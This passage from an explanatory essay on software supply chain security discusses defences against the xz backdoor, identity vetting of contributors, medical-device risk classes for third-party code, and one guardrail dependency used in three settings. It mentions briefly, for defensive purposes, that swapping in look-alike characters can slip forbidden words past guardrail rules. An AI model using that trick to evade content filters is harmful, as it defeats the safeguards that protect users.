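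The newer study is much bigger and better designed, but the overall score normally includes a check for known vulnerabilities, so part of the association may come from that check. The results for individual practices are also mixed. After matching, projects with more code review had more open vulnerabilities. Many of these vulnerabilities were in other people's code, which a project's own review does not cover, so this result does not mean review is harmful.

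Neither study measured whether projects with high scores accept fewer malicious changes. Honest researchers' projects also often score low. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) found a median of 2.9 for research software, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. Many evals start as research code, so rejecting them for a low average would exclude much useful work. The individual checks are more helpful because a maintainer can act on a result such as "build jobs have permission to change the code".

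### Which methods could have interrupted the xz attack?

Lins and colleagues divide the attack on XZ Utils into five stages and discuss defences that might have helped. They call their analysis preliminary. The table matches the main defences to the stages.

| Stage | Possible defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Paying or helping the maintainer; checking identity before promotion | A patient attacker can still do good work, and identities can be false |
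| Preparing the ground | Independent approval before a project reduces its own testing | The testing service leaves such choices to each project |
| Planting the files | A second reviewer; storing the commands that make test files instead of the files | The reviewer has to recognise the problem, and some test files are made by hand |
| Releasing the package | Building it automatically from Git | The attacker can move the hidden step into Git |
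| Using the backdoor | Running the compression library in a sandbox | Developers have to redesign each program that uses it |

Sandboxing works at scale in some products. Google isolated Android's media decoders after researchers found serious flaws in them, and the major browsers isolate their riskiest parts. Lins and colleagues consider the slowdown manageable and the time developers must spend on sandboxing the bigger obstacle.

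*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a defence that works even if nobody notices the malicious code. It separates the phases of a build so that test files can't end up in the finished library. Building XZ Utils this way keeps the backdoor out. Moving the hidden build step into Git should not defeat the defence either, because the step would still need the test files. An attacker who knew about the separation would presumably hide the code elsewhere, but probably somewhere that reviewers read more often.

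In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) examined how well existing security frameworks cover attacks like this. They analysed 106 reports on xz and two other major incidents and listed the recommended tasks that would counter the techniques involved. Of the 29 tasks for xz, SLSA contained 7%, Scorecard 14%, and the US government's broadest framework 69%. All ten frameworks together contained 90%. The missing tasks were supporting open-source projects financially, scanning development systems for unusual behaviour, and arranging in advance to work with other organisations during an incident.

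These percentages count every relevant task equally, although one good build rule may do more to stop the attack than ten general ones, so they are not the chances of stopping it. The links between techniques and tasks also depended partly on judgement. Hamer and colleagues kept a link if at least three of four methods produced it, and one method was a small language model that agreed with the researchers on 82% of a sample. The SLSA figure also predates SLSA's Source Track.

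They also noticed that the frameworks did not recommend adopting new versions in stages, as Debian does, although this limited the damage from xz.

### Checking the person or the code

Some practitioners would rather vet the people who contribute code than the code itself. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* reports the views of 12 people from six US government agencies, without attributing them to individuals. They found it difficult to establish the intent behind a commit, because a malicious change can look like a well-known type of programming mistake. One participant observed that people struggle to work out what disguised code does but are good at noticing that it has been disguised. A maintainer can therefore, without accusing anyone of malice, reject code that nobody can read.

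Several participants wanted to trust nobody by default. They worried about foreign influence and fake accounts, and reported that some organisations already check the identity of every open-source maintainer they rely on. Others called identity "an antithesis to the open-source community". They argued that a buyer of commercial software knows the company but can't see how it works, while a user of open source may not know the developers but can see their reputation and everything they did.

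One participant objected that hardly anyone checks contributions. They argued that somebody has to examine either who is committing or what they commit, and that many projects currently do neither.

Projects have good reason to let people contribute under pseudonyms. Lins and colleagues warn that identifying a privacy tool's maintainer could expose that person to repression or legal action in some countries. Someone who writes tests for censorship or surveillance in AI systems might face the same danger. Reviewers also can't judge a patch's quality from its author's real name, and a government that wanted to plant a backdoor could presumably supply convincing identity documents.

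The best argument for identity checks is that courts and employers can punish someone they can find. Lins and colleagues acknowledge, though, that governments don't typically apply the relevant laws to intelligence services. Checking identities would therefore deter a criminal or a resentful employee more than it would deter the kind of state-backed group that many people suspect in the xz case.

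Debian and the Tor anonymity network apply their strictest checks to the people with the most power. Before Debian adds a package maintainer's signing key to its official list, existing maintainers meet that person and check proof of identity. Tor relies on a small group of operators whom its community knows personally, and a majority of them must agree on each decision. A guardrail project could accept patches from anyone, review them all with the same care, and require two well-known maintainers to approve each release. It would lose very little by allowing pseudonymous patches, since reviewers would need to read the code even if they knew who wrote it.

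### Software of unknown provenance

No project has time to do all of this for every dependency. Medical device makers decide where to spend the effort based on how much harm a failure could cause. The international standard for their software, IEC 62304, has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which includes most open-source components. It covers ready-made software not developed for the device and older software without adequate development records.

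The standard sorts software into three classes by the injury its failure could cause, with class A for none, class B for minor injury, and class C for serious injury or death. Because nobody can reliably estimate how likely software is to fail, manufacturers have to assume that it will and work out what would happen. A safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a pump delivers a drug, can lower the class.

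For SOUP in the two higher classes, the manufacturer records the component's exact version, what it must do, and what it needs to run. The manufacturer also checks the published list of known bugs for any that could cause harm. The approach works for volunteer projects because it requires nothing from the original developers.

ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project that began in 2019, applies similar thinking to a much larger component. Linux is too big and changes too quickly for anyone to read all of it, so ELISA's working groups start with a particular use, identify the dangers a fault in Linux could contribute to, and trace these back to the relevant parts of the system. One group has analysed an open-source artificial pancreas. ELISA does not certify Linux, and the company that sells the finished product remains responsible for its safety.

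These approaches were designed mainly for accidental faults. A manufacturer who read the list of known bugs in xz 5.6.0 on the day it was released would have found no mention of the backdoor. Safety engineers also often rely on two independent parts being unlikely to fail at the same time, but an attacker can make both fail together.

### One guardrail dependency in three settings

Suppose three organisations use the same version of a small open-source library that converts look-alike characters into ordinary letters before a guardrail applies its rules. Without the library, someone could get a forbidden word past the rules by replacing one letter with a similar one from another alphabet.

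| Use of the guardrail | Worst result if the library misses characters | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking swear words in a company's writing assistant | Somebody reads a rude word | Pin the version and run the guardrail's own tests |
| Keeping customers' addresses out of a shop's chatbot | Addresses leak | Also read the bug list, test with unusual characters, and have a second person approve updates |
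| Stopping a hospital's chatbot from suggesting drug doses | A patient takes a fatal dose | Also read every new version, rebuild it from source, and pay for an outside audit |

If the library has 2,000 lines and a careful reader covers 200 an hour, a first reading takes ten hours. That is easy to justify for the hospital but hard to justify for the swear filter. The hospital should still assume that the library will fail one day. It could have a pharmacist approve every answer about medicines, so that a missed character would harm a patient only if the pharmacist also made a mistake. This may improve safety more than the audit does, but it takes staff time every day.

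The ranking changes if the library is malicious. In the writing assistant, it could copy every confidential document that employees paste in, as well as any passwords stored on the machine. The swear filter may therefore be the most attractive of the three to a thief, even though it is the least important by the medical standard's reasoning.

A maintainer should therefore consider separately what happens if a dependency does its job badly and what it could reach if someone took it over. For the writing assistant, restricting the library's access makes more sense than an expensive audit. The company could run the library in a separate process without access to passwords, the network or stored documents. A malicious version could still read the text it processed, but it would have no easy way to send that text anywhere.
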